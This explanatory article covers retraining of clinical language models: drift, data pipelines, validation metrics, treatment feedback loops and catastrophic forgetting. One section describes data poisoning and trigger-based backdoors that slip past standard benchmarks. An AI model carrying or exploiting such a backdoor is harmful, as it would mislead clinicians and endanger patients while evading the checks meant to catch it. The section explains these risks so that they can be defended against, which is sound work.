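# Performance loss and data poisoning when clinical language models are retrained on new patient data

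## How clinical language models are retrained

A clinical language model is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that a developer has adapted to medical text or that clinicians use in patient care. Hospitals and software companies retrain these models on new patient records to keep them current. Retraining here means training a model further on new data or training a replacement on an updated dataset. Retraining can make a model worse, because the new records may contain mistakes, text written by another model, or deliberately falsified entries, and the retrained model may lose abilities the old one had. Silent degradation is a loss of performance that routine checks do not show.

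Clinical language models do a lot of paperwork. Epic, the largest US maker of electronic health record software, has an assistant that summarises a patient's chart before a visit at more than 300 healthcare organisations, and another tool that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Other systems extract facts. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses one to find patients' social needs. Some systems now also advise clinicians. Abridge (2026), whose note-drafting software handles more than 100 million conversations a year, has added suggestions of topics to raise during the visit. A language model can also read a discharge note and predict the probability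 that the patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

### Why a model goes out of date

A model's knowledge ends with its last training data, but medicine and its paperwork keep changing. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call the result knowledge staleness. Their examples are a model that applies outdated diagnostic criteria and one that misses a new disease such as COVID-19. The general term for the underlying change is drift, which takes several forms. Here, X stands for the model's input (a note, a set of lab results) and Y for the correct output (a diagnosis, a readmission).

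In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct output for a given input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a developer trains a model on elderly patients and a hospital uses it on younger ones, and the same diagnostic rules apply to both groups.

In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but patients with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, in an outbreak a disease suddenly becomes more common, but each case has the usual symptoms.

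In concept drift, the relationship between input and output, P(Y|X), changes. For example, after a new guideline moves a diagnostic threshold, doctors diagnose a disease in a patient whom they would have called healthy a year earlier on the same test results.

Recent records help with all of these, but concept drift is harder to handle because the answers in the old examples are now wrong. A developer who simply adds new notes to the old ones trains the model on contradictory examples.

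### Ways of changing a model

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word over a huge body of unlabelled text. Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the same training on text from one field. The practice has a fairly long record in medicine, which *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) traces through models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes the continued pretraining of a Hebrew model on hospital records from internal medicine, emergency and maternity departments.

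Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, using a smaller set of examples made for a particular job, such as discharge notes marked "readmitted" or "not readmitted". The best-documented hospital case is Lang1, a family of models that NYU Langone Health in New York pretrained from scratch on web text and its own notes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues found in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025) that Lang1's reading comprehension improved steadily during pretraining, but its predictions of outcomes such as readmission stayed near chance until it was fine-tuned.

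Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. Suppose one layer of a model is a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Only B and A change during training. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the layer. In the experiments of Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, full fine-tuning adjusted 222 million parameters and a LoRA variant 2.5 million. NYU used LoRA only for a 70-billion-parameter model that was too big for its memory otherwise. A hospital can also take an adapter off again and have the old model back, which is harder after full fine-tuning unless someone kept a copy. (Few trainable numbers does not mean a small change in behaviour.)

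Clinicians' feedback is another source of training data. When a doctor corrects a drafted note and signs it, a developer can fine-tune the model on the signed version or train it to prefer that version over the draft. Unedited notes are the weak point of this method because they count as approval whether or not the doctor read them.

Unlike retraining, retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that uses retrieval with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The software looks up patient data, hospital documents and medical literature and gives them to the model along with the question. Staff update the system by replacing documents. A false document will still corrupt the answers that draw on it, but staff can fix the problem by deleting the document. The effect of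 a false record is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it.

### Who retrains, and how often

Little is public about how clinical language models are retrained. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey that put AI adoption among physicians at 81%, but adoption figures include models that nobody has trained on local records. Companies that describe their updates tend to leave out what changed inside the model.

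NYU is the clearest example of a hospital training its own model. Lang1 was trained on NYU notes from 2003 to 2023, which contain 14.5 times as many words as an earlier collection that ended in May 2020. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of training the one-billion-parameter version at about $180,000 (30 days on 64 high-end chips), and they argue that a hospital with its own model can adapt it as documentation, billing codes and patients change. Most hospitals will not train a model from scratch. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, consider this impractical for most developers, who instead fine-tune an open model or use retrieval.

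The vendor Abridge released several updates for medical specialties in December 2025. It ships updates "quietly", with no action by the hospital, according to its *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026). The company tracks star ratings and how heavily clinicians edit their notes, and uses both to decide when an update is ready for everyone. It does not say whether it also trains on the edits, or whether its updates change the model's weights at all. Abridge and the chipmaker NVIDIA are building a model that will be trained in several stages on de-identified data. Mayo Clinic and Microsoft are also developing a model, which they intend to refine "through real-world use", but they do not say how often.

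Epic's Curiosity is similar to a clinical language model, but it learns from sequences of diagnoses, medications and lab results instead of notes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes pretraining on data from 118 million patients, and Epic plans to release the model in March 2027. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight*, the underlying dataset is continuously updated, but we can't infer from this how often Epic will retrain the model on it.

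Smaller vendors differ on whether to train on customers' data. nVoq (2025) lets a customer choose a model that is trained on its own de-identified records and that no one else can use, while Twofold's contracts prohibit training on recordings, notes or clinicians' edits. Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* describes some agreements that fail to define how the vendor may use patient data. A hospital that signs one may not know whether the model it uses was trained on its notes.

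### One batch of notes, from collection to training

This section uses a year of discharge notes from a large hospital as its example. Most of the detail comes from NYU's procedure, and the model can be damaged at every step.

Staff begin by querying the record system and exporting the results. If one department has moved to new software and the export misses its notes, the training data will leave out its patients. Clinicians often copy the previous visit's note and edit it, as the Hebrew team found, so a medication that a patient stopped years ago can appear in many notes, each of which becomes a training example. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check AI-drafted notes before they enter the record, but any errors staff miss look like the rest of the text, as do falsified entries. Goh and colleagues advise developers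 to document which systems and periods the notes came from, which at least makes it possible to trace a bad batch later.

De-identification removes names, dates and other details that could identify the patient. Software that removes too much may treat "Parkinson" as a surname and delete part of a diagnosis. Removing dates can obscure the order of events.

The next step is filtering. NYU standardised punctuation, dropped notes of fewer than ten words and removed non-ASCII characters. Such rules are sensible but can still do harm. In a hypothetical note, removing non-ASCII characters would turn "50 µg" into "50 g", a dose a million times larger, unless an earlier step had spelled out the unit.

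Labelling attaches to each note the answer the model should learn to predict. NYU labelled a discharge note positive if the patient was readmitted within 30 days, and an admission note positive for insurance denial if the insurer first refused the claim, even if it paid on appeal. Such labels are easy to extract from hospital databases, but they can be wrong where the data is incomplete. For example, a patient readmitted to a different hospital may appear in the local data as one who stayed well.

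The main accidental risk during training is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as its weights change to fit new material. The starting model may also be compromised if someone tampered with an open model before the hospital downloaded it. NYU's pipeline sent alerts when the loss (the running measure of prediction error) jumped, and the team then returned to the last stable version. These alerts catch unstable training but can miss consistently wrong labels, because the loss curve can stay smooth.

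### Validation and release

Validation tests the model on notes kept out of training, usually by measuring sensitivity and specificity. Say 10 of 100 discharged patients are readmitted within 30 days, and the model flags 20 patients, including 8 of those 10. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 8/10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly does not flag, is 78/90, or about 87%.

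Both figures depend on where the hospital sets the threshold for a flag. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Suppose two readmitted patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The readmitted patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Without fine-tuning, the models that Jiang and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.72 on four of five hospital tasks. AUROC does not measure calibration, the match between stated risks and actual frequencies, so calibration must be checked separately. Halving every score in the example would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but make the stated risks badly wrong.

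Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each actual next word. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. Probabilities of 1/2 and then 1/8 also give 4. Perplexity is convenient because it can be computed without labels, but a model can predict the wording of a note very well and still be wrong about the patient.

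The choice of test notes matters as much as the measure. For readmission, NYU trained a model on most of its notes from 2013 to May 2021 and tested it on a random tenth from the same period, then on notes from late 2021 and from 2024. Testing on the later notes is closer to real use. If the batch is bad, a random tenth also contains the same wrong labels and falsified entries as the training set, so a model that has learned the error is marked as correct.

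Release is often gradual. Abridge evaluates a model through automated scoring and review by clinicians and outside auditors, then releases it in four phases to growing groups of users. Once in use, the model begins to influence the records used for later retraining, which creates a feedback loop. For example, a readmission warning prompts a follow-up call, and the patient stays at home. The next batch of data then contains a worrying discharge note labelled "not readmitted", and training on that label teaches the new model that such patients are safe.

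### Accident, contamination and poisoning

Whether a wrong dose in a training note is accidental or deliberate affects what a defender should look for, even though the error looks the same in the note. Accidental errors, such as miscoded diagnoses, copied paragraphs and broken exports, reflect how the hospital keeps its records. They can be numerous, but nobody has chosen them to get past a filter.

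AI-written text contaminates training data without any hostile intent. Each note may be accurate, but models write more uniformly than people do, and repeated training on large amounts of such text can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. An attacker can choose entries that look ordinary and all push the model in the same direction. The effect may be general, such as playing down a drug's side effects for every patient, or it may be a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of tested inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. A large enough sample of ordinary cases can in principle reveal a general effect, if the test includes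 questions about the affected drug, but no number of ordinary cases will reveal a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Goh and colleagues warn that poisoned models can score about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models.

### What keeps the damage out of sight

Average accuracy can stay the same after retraining even if a model gets much worse on rare cases. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 1,000 test notes, including 90% of the 50 that concern a rare disease. After retraining, it is right on 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones. That makes 874 plus 26 correct answers, or 900, so overall accuracy is still 90%. Zeng and colleagues call an update a "silent regression" when it improves a model on new data but makes it worse at tests it had already passed.

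Outcomes also arrive late. Nobody can score a 30-day readmission prediction until 30 days have passed, and an insurance appeal may take longer. A hospital that updates its model every month would install the next version before it had full results for the last one.

Much of a clinical language model's output is never labeled as right or wrong. For example, no database field records that a summary left out an allergy. Guan and colleagues explain that without labels, a hospital can compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones and look for a change in the pattern. This comparison can miss errors, because a model can flag the same share of patients as before but flag the wrong ones.

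Clinicians may still notice errors and report them. At Yuksel's hospital, however, feedback fell from its level in the one-month pilot with 28 physicians as the assistant became routine, even though the system spread to 1,028 users.

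## Studies of hospital records over time

Hospital records are dated, so researchers can train a model on records from one period and test it on records from a later one. This lets them measure how the model's performance changes over time without waiting years for the result. Most of these studies test risk-prediction models, which use a patient's data to estimate the probability of an event such as death or kidney injury. A few test language models on medical text.

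### Models left alone

In *Time Matters*, Liu, He and Huang ran the most direct test on language models. They divided each of three collections of medical text into four periods, trained a model on each period, and tested every model on all four. The first collection contained 331,794 hospital notes from 2008 to 2019, and the task was to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. The second task was to find protein names in research abstracts, and the third was to answer 5,046 biomedical questions from short passages.

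The score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j is p(i, j). The performance loss from the time gap is p(j, j) − p(i, j), the score of a model trained on the test period minus the score of one trained on another period. Both models are tested on the same notes, so a period with unusually hard notes doesn't look like ageing.

Models lost accuracy in almost every cross-period test of diagnosis coding and protein names, and they usually lost more when the gap between training and test periods was wider. Models trained on recent text also did worse on old text, so the problem in these two tasks is a mismatch between the periods, in either direction. In question answering, models trained on old questions did worse on recent ones, but models trained on recent questions did well on old ones. Liu and colleagues attributed this to COVID-19, and checked by scoring the models on pandemic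 questions alone. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with an expert's answer, the model trained on 2013–2015 scored 0.376 and the model trained on 2021–2023 scored 0.419. But the model trained on 2016–2018 scored only 0.352, although both older models predate the pandemic, so some of these differences are probably noise.

Some of the measured loss has causes other than time. The four "periods" of protein data come from separate competitions, one about infectious diseases and another about chemical changes to proteins and DNA, so the subject changed along with the year. Some older hospital notes had codes only from a previous edition of the diagnosis list, which the team converted with software, and conversion errors would look like drift. The experiments also used small models such as ClinicalBERT. I expect a large current model would lose less from changes in wording alone, but these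 experiments can't show whether it would.

Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2026), in *Clinical-ShiftEval*, studied more abrupt changes. Their framework takes real clinical text, in this case Chilean waiting-list referrals, and imposes a controlled change between a first and a second period. One change, label-set incompatibility, alters the list of possible answers. For example, if a hospital splits orthopaedics into knee and spine clinics, a classifier with a fixed list of outputs cannot assign referrals to the new clinics. The other change, task definition evolution, is a pure form of concept drift in which the possible answers stay the same but the rule for choosing between them changes. If a health ministry adds a disease to its priority list, a referral for that disease that was correctly labelled "not priority" last year should be labelled "priority" this year.

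Villena and colleagues measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The performance of conventional classifiers fell by up to 82% under the first change and up to 43% under the second. If these are relative losses, the largest would reduce an F1 of 0.80 to 0.14 under the first change and 0.46 under the second. The researchers chose the size of each change, so the figures show how much a reorganisation or a new guideline can harm a model, but not how fast models decay in ordinary years.

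In ordinary years the loss can be much smaller. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues followed six risk-prediction models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using about 370,000 cases. A small language model extracted diagnoses from the clinical notes, and the risk models used these along with lab results and vital signs. The team trained on earlier years and tested on later ones up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. At one hospital, the AUROC for kidney injury was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts also did not surge during the pandemic, unlike those from a sepsis model that another hospital switched off in 2020.

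Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium. To find out whether this mattered for decisions, the team calculated net benefit, which gives credit for true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts among n patients, and p is the risk at which a clinician would act. At p = 10%, nine false alerts offset one true alert. A model that raises 15 true and 90 false alerts among 1,000 patients has a net benefit of 0.015 − 0.010, or 0.005. Net benefit did not change significantly over the years. This is compatible with worse calibration, because a patient whose predicted risk rises from 40% to 60% is above the 10% threshold both times.

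The German result is reassuring, with some reservations. Sepsis affected only about 2% of patients, so a significance test could miss a moderate decline in performance. The team also chose its years partly to avoid others in which mislabelling had distorted the case counts, which a hospital running a live model cannot do. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a medical software company. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes a worse pattern in the wider literature, with most clinical AI models losing substantial effectiveness within years of deployment.

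Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a risk-prediction model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 estimated, over the next six years, which patients would need a hospital bed. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 in training to 0.875 in those years, but its average daily error in the number of beds also rose, from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right number of admissions, which a hospital checking only AUROC would have missed.

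### What retraining recovers

Retraining improved performance in the emergency department simulation. AUROC averaged 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months, compared with 0.875 for the model that was never retrained. Retraining every six months also raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. The original model's performance had declined mostly between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic changed who came to hospital.

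How soon retraining becomes worthwhile depends on how fast correct examples of the new practice arrive. Villena and colleagues compared retraining with in-context learning, in which a large language model receives instructions or examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. In-context learning limited the F1 loss to 35% when the list of answers changed and to 10% when the rule changed. A hybrid approach limited it to about 8% in both cases. Incremental retraining gradually restored performance, but it outperformed both alternatives only after the training data included at least 30% of the second period's records.

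If a new rule takes effect on 1 January and referrals arrive evenly through the year, 30% of the year's referrals will have arrived by about 20 April, and staff will still have to label them under the new rule. A hospital that retrains in February could release a model that does worse than a rewritten prompt. The 30% figure is specific to this collection, though. A model probably needs a certain number of examples, not a certain percentage, so a large hospital may collect enough in a few weeks.

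In both studies, the tested models had not influenced the care described in the records. Retraining is easier under those conditions than in a hospital where clinicians have been acting on the model's output.

### New errors behind a better average

An update can raise accuracy and still make a model less useful to the people who rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that predicts readmission in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. The old version is 95% accurate, and doctors have learned that they can trust it on elderly patients. The new version is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients that the old one did not.

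A hypothetical example shows how updating to a more accurate model can make care worse. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients. A doctor who knows the old model checks its answers for younger patients and accepts the rest. If she catches every error she looks for, none get through. After the update she keeps the same habit and misses all 20 errors, even though the model's accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%.

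Backward compatibility measures how much of the old model's correct behaviour survives an update:

C_BT = (patients both models get right) / (patients the old model gets right)

In the example, the old model is correct for 950 patients and the new one is still correct for 930 of them, so C_BT is 930/950, or about 0.98. Despite this high score, accuracy on elderly patients fell from 100% to 90%. C_BT needs to be broken down by patient group just as much as accuracy does.

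C_BT also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold for a positive prediction. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, show two risk-prediction models that both rank every patient perfectly, yet C_BT ranges from 0.5 to 1 as the new model's threshold moves. They propose a measure that uses only the ranking, based on the same pairs of patients as AUROC. Rank-based compatibility is:

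C_R = (pairs both models rank correctly) / (pairs the old model ranks correctly)

In the AUROC example from the first section, the model gave two readmitted patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three other patients 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it ranked five of six pairs correctly. Suppose an updated model gives the readmitted patients 0.9 and 0.7 and the others 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. It also ranks five of six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But while it corrects the pair the original model got wrong, it misranks one of the five pairs the original got right, so C_R is 4/5.

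Two AUROCs alone put a floor under C_R. If the new model is at least as good as the old one, and both are better than chance, then:

C_R ≥ (AUROC_old + AUROC_new − 1) / AUROC_old

For two models with an AUROC of 5/6, the floor is 4/5, so the update in the example is as disruptive as it could be. The floor rises as models improve, because a model that makes fewer errors can introduce fewer new ones.

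Ötles and colleagues then tested real updates on intensive care records, using logistic regression to predict death in hospital. They trained an original model on data from 1,000 patients and updates on data from 5,000 others, and repeated the procedure 40 times. Standard training gave an average C_R of 0.947, even with a choice among 150 candidate updates, meaning that the updated model misranked about one in 19 pairs that the original had ranked correctly. Adding a penalty for such pairs during training raised C_R to 0.966, with no significant loss of AUROC. A hospital can use C_R to check an update before releasing it, but nobody has shown how high it must be for clinicians to keep trusting a model, and the team did not test the measure with users.

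Compatibility counts only what an update breaks. The flip rate counts every change of answer, including corrections:

flip rate = (patients whose prediction changes between two versions) / (all patients)

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured how retraining affected a logistic regression model for patients with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The team used four datasets with 496 participants under the age of 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations from glucose monitors. They split each dataset into six batches by date and compared a model that was not retrained with models retrained on all past data, only the latest batch, or a random sample of past data.

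Retraining on all past data or on a random sample gave the best AUROC, about 0.65. Using only the latest batch gave about 0.60, roughly the same as never updating. Between consecutive versions, from 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. Bilionis and colleagues counted a person's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped, and the burden fell unevenly:

| Comparison | Share with unstable predictions | Share in the other group |
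| --- | --- | --- |
| Older and younger children | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Girls and boys | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Lower and higher household income | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Lower and higher caregiver education | 5.1% | 4.4% |

Overall accuracy did not always show these differences. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 participants, so a gap of one percentage point amounts to one or two people. The age gap is more persuasive. The fairness results only partly support the team's conclusion that training on the latest batch alone widens gaps between groups. This strategy did so for age, but for sex it produced the smallest gaps in both sensitivity and the share of positive predictions.

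Predictions can flip without any change in medicine. Bilionis and colleagues compared models that performed almost equally well on the same data and found that pairs of them disagreed on about 20% to 32% of predictions. A weak model leaves many patients close to the threshold, where a small change in the weights flips the prediction. The models in this study were weak, with an AUROC of 0.65, so predictions from stronger models would probably flip less often.

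All three measures require an output that is clearly right or wrong, or at least a score, so they apply directly to a language model that predicts readmission or assigns diagnosis codes. For summaries, someone must first decide what counts as a change. Two versions of the model can word a medication list differently without changing its meaning, but a single missing allergy is a new error. A developer would have to compare facts, such as whether each allergy in the chart appears in both versions' summaries.

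### When treatment changes the training data

When a warning prevents a bad outcome, the patient's record gets a misleading label, as in the readmission example in the first section. A model retrained several times on such records can stop giving the warning and later start again.

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with a certain pattern of test results, and 40% of them deteriorate if nobody intervenes. A model learns this risk and flags everyone at or above 20%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and only 100 deteriorate. A model retrained on that year's records learns a risk of 10% and stops flagging these patients. Without the warning, doctors no longer intervene, and 400 patients deteriorate the next year. A model retrained on those records would learn a risk of 40% and flag the patients again.

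Keeping old records delays the failure. With one untreated year and one treated year, the model estimates the risk at 25% and keeps flagging patients. A second treated year lowers the estimate to 20%, and a third lowers it to 17.5%, at which point the model stops flagging them. Every recorded outcome is accurate, but the records from treated years don't show the risk without treatment, which is what the hospital needs to know.

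Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022; published in a medical journal in 2023), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process on about 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury from demographics, vital signs and lab results, and none used a language model. When a simulated prediction led to a patient being saved, the researchers changed the recorded outcome from bad to good, which they call a label inversion. The effective intervention rate is the share of correct warnings that lead to a label inversion. In the invented example, warnings saved 300 of 400 patients, a rate of 0.75. This is the highest rate the team simulated, and the lowest above zero was 0.05.

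In the first scenario, the researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained a mortality prediction model after each period, resetting its threshold each time so that it caught 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% relative to its starting value, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*. In the preprint, the 39% loss was a drop from 0.44 to 0.27, or 17 percentage points, at an effective intervention rate of only 0.05. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the invented example.

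In the simulation, the loss levelled off after two or three retrainings. Specificity also varied a lot between periods. Its average over all retrainings was 0.48 at the lowest rate, down 20% from 0.60, and 0.41 when half of the correct warnings saved a patient.

In the second scenario, no model is retrained. A hospital uses a model to prevent kidney injury, and a developer later trains a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours, so preventing the injury would also have prevented some of the deaths. At the lowest rate, this changed 18 labels, and specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. At a rate of 0.5, it changed 185 labels, and specificity fell to 0.54. The developer of the new model might not know that the first model was in use.

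In the third scenario, two models make predictions about the same patient at the same time. Once a doctor acts on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction is out of date. When doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, accuracy barely changed. When they acted on 75%, it fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. This loss comes from using the models together and can occur without retraining.

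The first result is surprisingly large. At an effective intervention rate of 0.05, treatment in the invented example would lower the recorded risk only from 40% to 38%, which is too small a change to matter at any sensible threshold. The simulation's assumption about neglect may explain part of the gap. Vaid and colleagues changed the outcome to death in 1% of cases where the model correctly predicted survival, as if staff had given the patient too little attention. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 die, with sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 44%, treatment would change the outcome of about 4.5 patients (5% of 90) and neglect would change about 4 (1% of 396). Deaths among patients who looked safe reduce specificity especially, because a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold to reach them. Vaid and colleagues do report that retraining impairs the model even with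 minimal or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

Real data from one hospital suggest a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a risk-prediction model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often a warning prevented deterioration, then used the estimates to simulate retraining. An effective intervention rate of about 0.1 fitted the hospital best. Each retraining lowered AUROC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time. The intervention rate was twice the lowest rate in the New York and Boston simulation, but the loss was much smaller. Both studies found that treatment affects retraining, but the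 size of the effect is uncertain because they differ in patients, models and assumptions.

Possible repairs have costs of their own. A developer can leave out patients whose treatment the model influenced, and Colacci and colleagues found that removing possibly affected outcomes may help. In the invented example, however, doctors treated everyone with the dangerous pattern, so removing them would leave the new model with no examples of it. A developer can instead add a marker for patients whose doctors acted on a prediction. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, models relied too heavily on the marker and did worse on future patients. Both repairs also require the hospital to record who acted on which prediction. Vaid recommends that health systems start doing so promptly, in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

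### Treatment feedback in language models

Vaid and colleagues argue that models trained on notes face the same problem, because the damage is in the recorded outcome, not the input format. This argument is convincing for language models that predict outcomes. NYU's Lang1 learned to predict readmission from the same kind of label, and its insurance task has a similar weakness. If staff see a predicted denial and add the missing paperwork, the insurer pays, and the next training set contains a weak claim labelled "not denied". Neither simulation tested a language model, so their percentages don't apply to language models.

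A note may contain information that a table of lab results lacks. If a discharge note records that an alert led to a transfer to intensive care, a language model could in principle learn that the patient did well because of the transfer. It could also learn a false association, as the simulated models did with their marker, and treat any mention of an alert as a sign of safety. Many notes will not mention the alert.

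Extraction and summarising are less exposed to this feedback loop because treating a patient today does not change which allergies the chart listed yesterday. Vaid and colleagues consider diagnostic models immune to label inversion for the same reason. But a model that helps select patients for urgent care can still change the outcomes that other models learn from. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that an editorial accompanying the journal version compared the simulated decline to the collapse of language models trained on their own output. The mechanisms differ because feedback through AI-written notes changes the text a model learns from, while feedback through treatment can mislead a model even if people wrote all of the text.

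## Experiments on forgetting after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even when every new note and label is accurate. It changes the weights to reduce errors on the new examples, but the model uses the same weights for its other tasks. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on discharge notes, nothing in the training discourages changes that make it worse at reading lab reports or refusing dangerous requests. The result can be catastrophic forgetting, which researchers measure by testing the model on its old tasks before and after training. Researchers found very large losses in some experiments, but in others medical training improved the model with little forgetting.

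### Why small weight changes can do damage

Suppose a model has finished learning an old task and its weights are θ*. Fine-tuning on new data changes them by d. A standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives the loss on the old task after the change:

L_old(θ* + d) ≈ L_old(θ*) + g'd + ½ d'Hd

Here g is the slope of the old loss at θ*, and H is its curvature, a matrix that describes how the slope changes as the weights move. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number. At an optimum the slope is zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would still reduce the loss. The middle term disappears, which leaves:

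rise in old-task loss ≈ ½ d'Hd

In a model with two weights, suppose the Hessian H of the loss on the old data has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises that loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01, or 0.5, while moving the second weight by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Doubling either step quadruples the increase. Forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that improves performance on the new notes, so LoRA can still cause a lot of forgetting.

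The approximation fails for large changes. Developers also rarely train a large language model all the way to an optimum, so g'd is usually not exactly zero. If g'd is negative and large enough, training on new data improves the old task. H is also too large to calculate in full. For a model with 222 million weights, it would have about 49 quadrillion entries.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

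Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so that training also reduces the loss on the old examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself can replace the original data without loss of performance. Even with replay, a model's limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable. Replay also takes more computing time, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping old notes or sharing them with the next hospital that trains the model. Self-generated text avoids the privacy problem only if the model does not reproduce real patients' details, and it can carry over the old model's mistakes.

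A weight penalty needs no old records during the update. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

F_i is the Fisher information for weight i, an estimate of how sensitive the old task is to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too high, the model barely learns the new task, and if it is too low, the model forgets the old one. The penalty has the same form as ½ d'Hd, with λF_i on the diagonal of H and zeros elsewhere. Because of those zeros, the penalty misses the damage that changes to two weights can do together when each change is harmless alone. The developer must also store the old weights and an F value for each of them. A simpler L2 penalty treats all weights as equally important.

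Adapters are small trainable modules inside a frozen model. If each task has its own adapter, training on a new task leaves the old adapters unchanged. However, the software must choose the right adapter for each input, and a small adapter may not have enough capacity for a hard task. Separate adapters are also less useful when the new data is another year of discharge notes for the same task. Further training of the old adapter can still cause forgetting, and a new adapter starts without what the old one learned from earlier patients.

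### Ten medical tasks in a row

Zeng and colleagues compared these remedies by fine-tuning a model on ten public datasets, one after another. The tasks were biomedical question answering, fact checking, finding relations such as drug interactions, classifying documents and assigning topics to COVID-19 papers. They used at most 1,000 training examples from each dataset. They repeated the training with the datasets in eight orders, because the model has more time to forget tasks it learns early.

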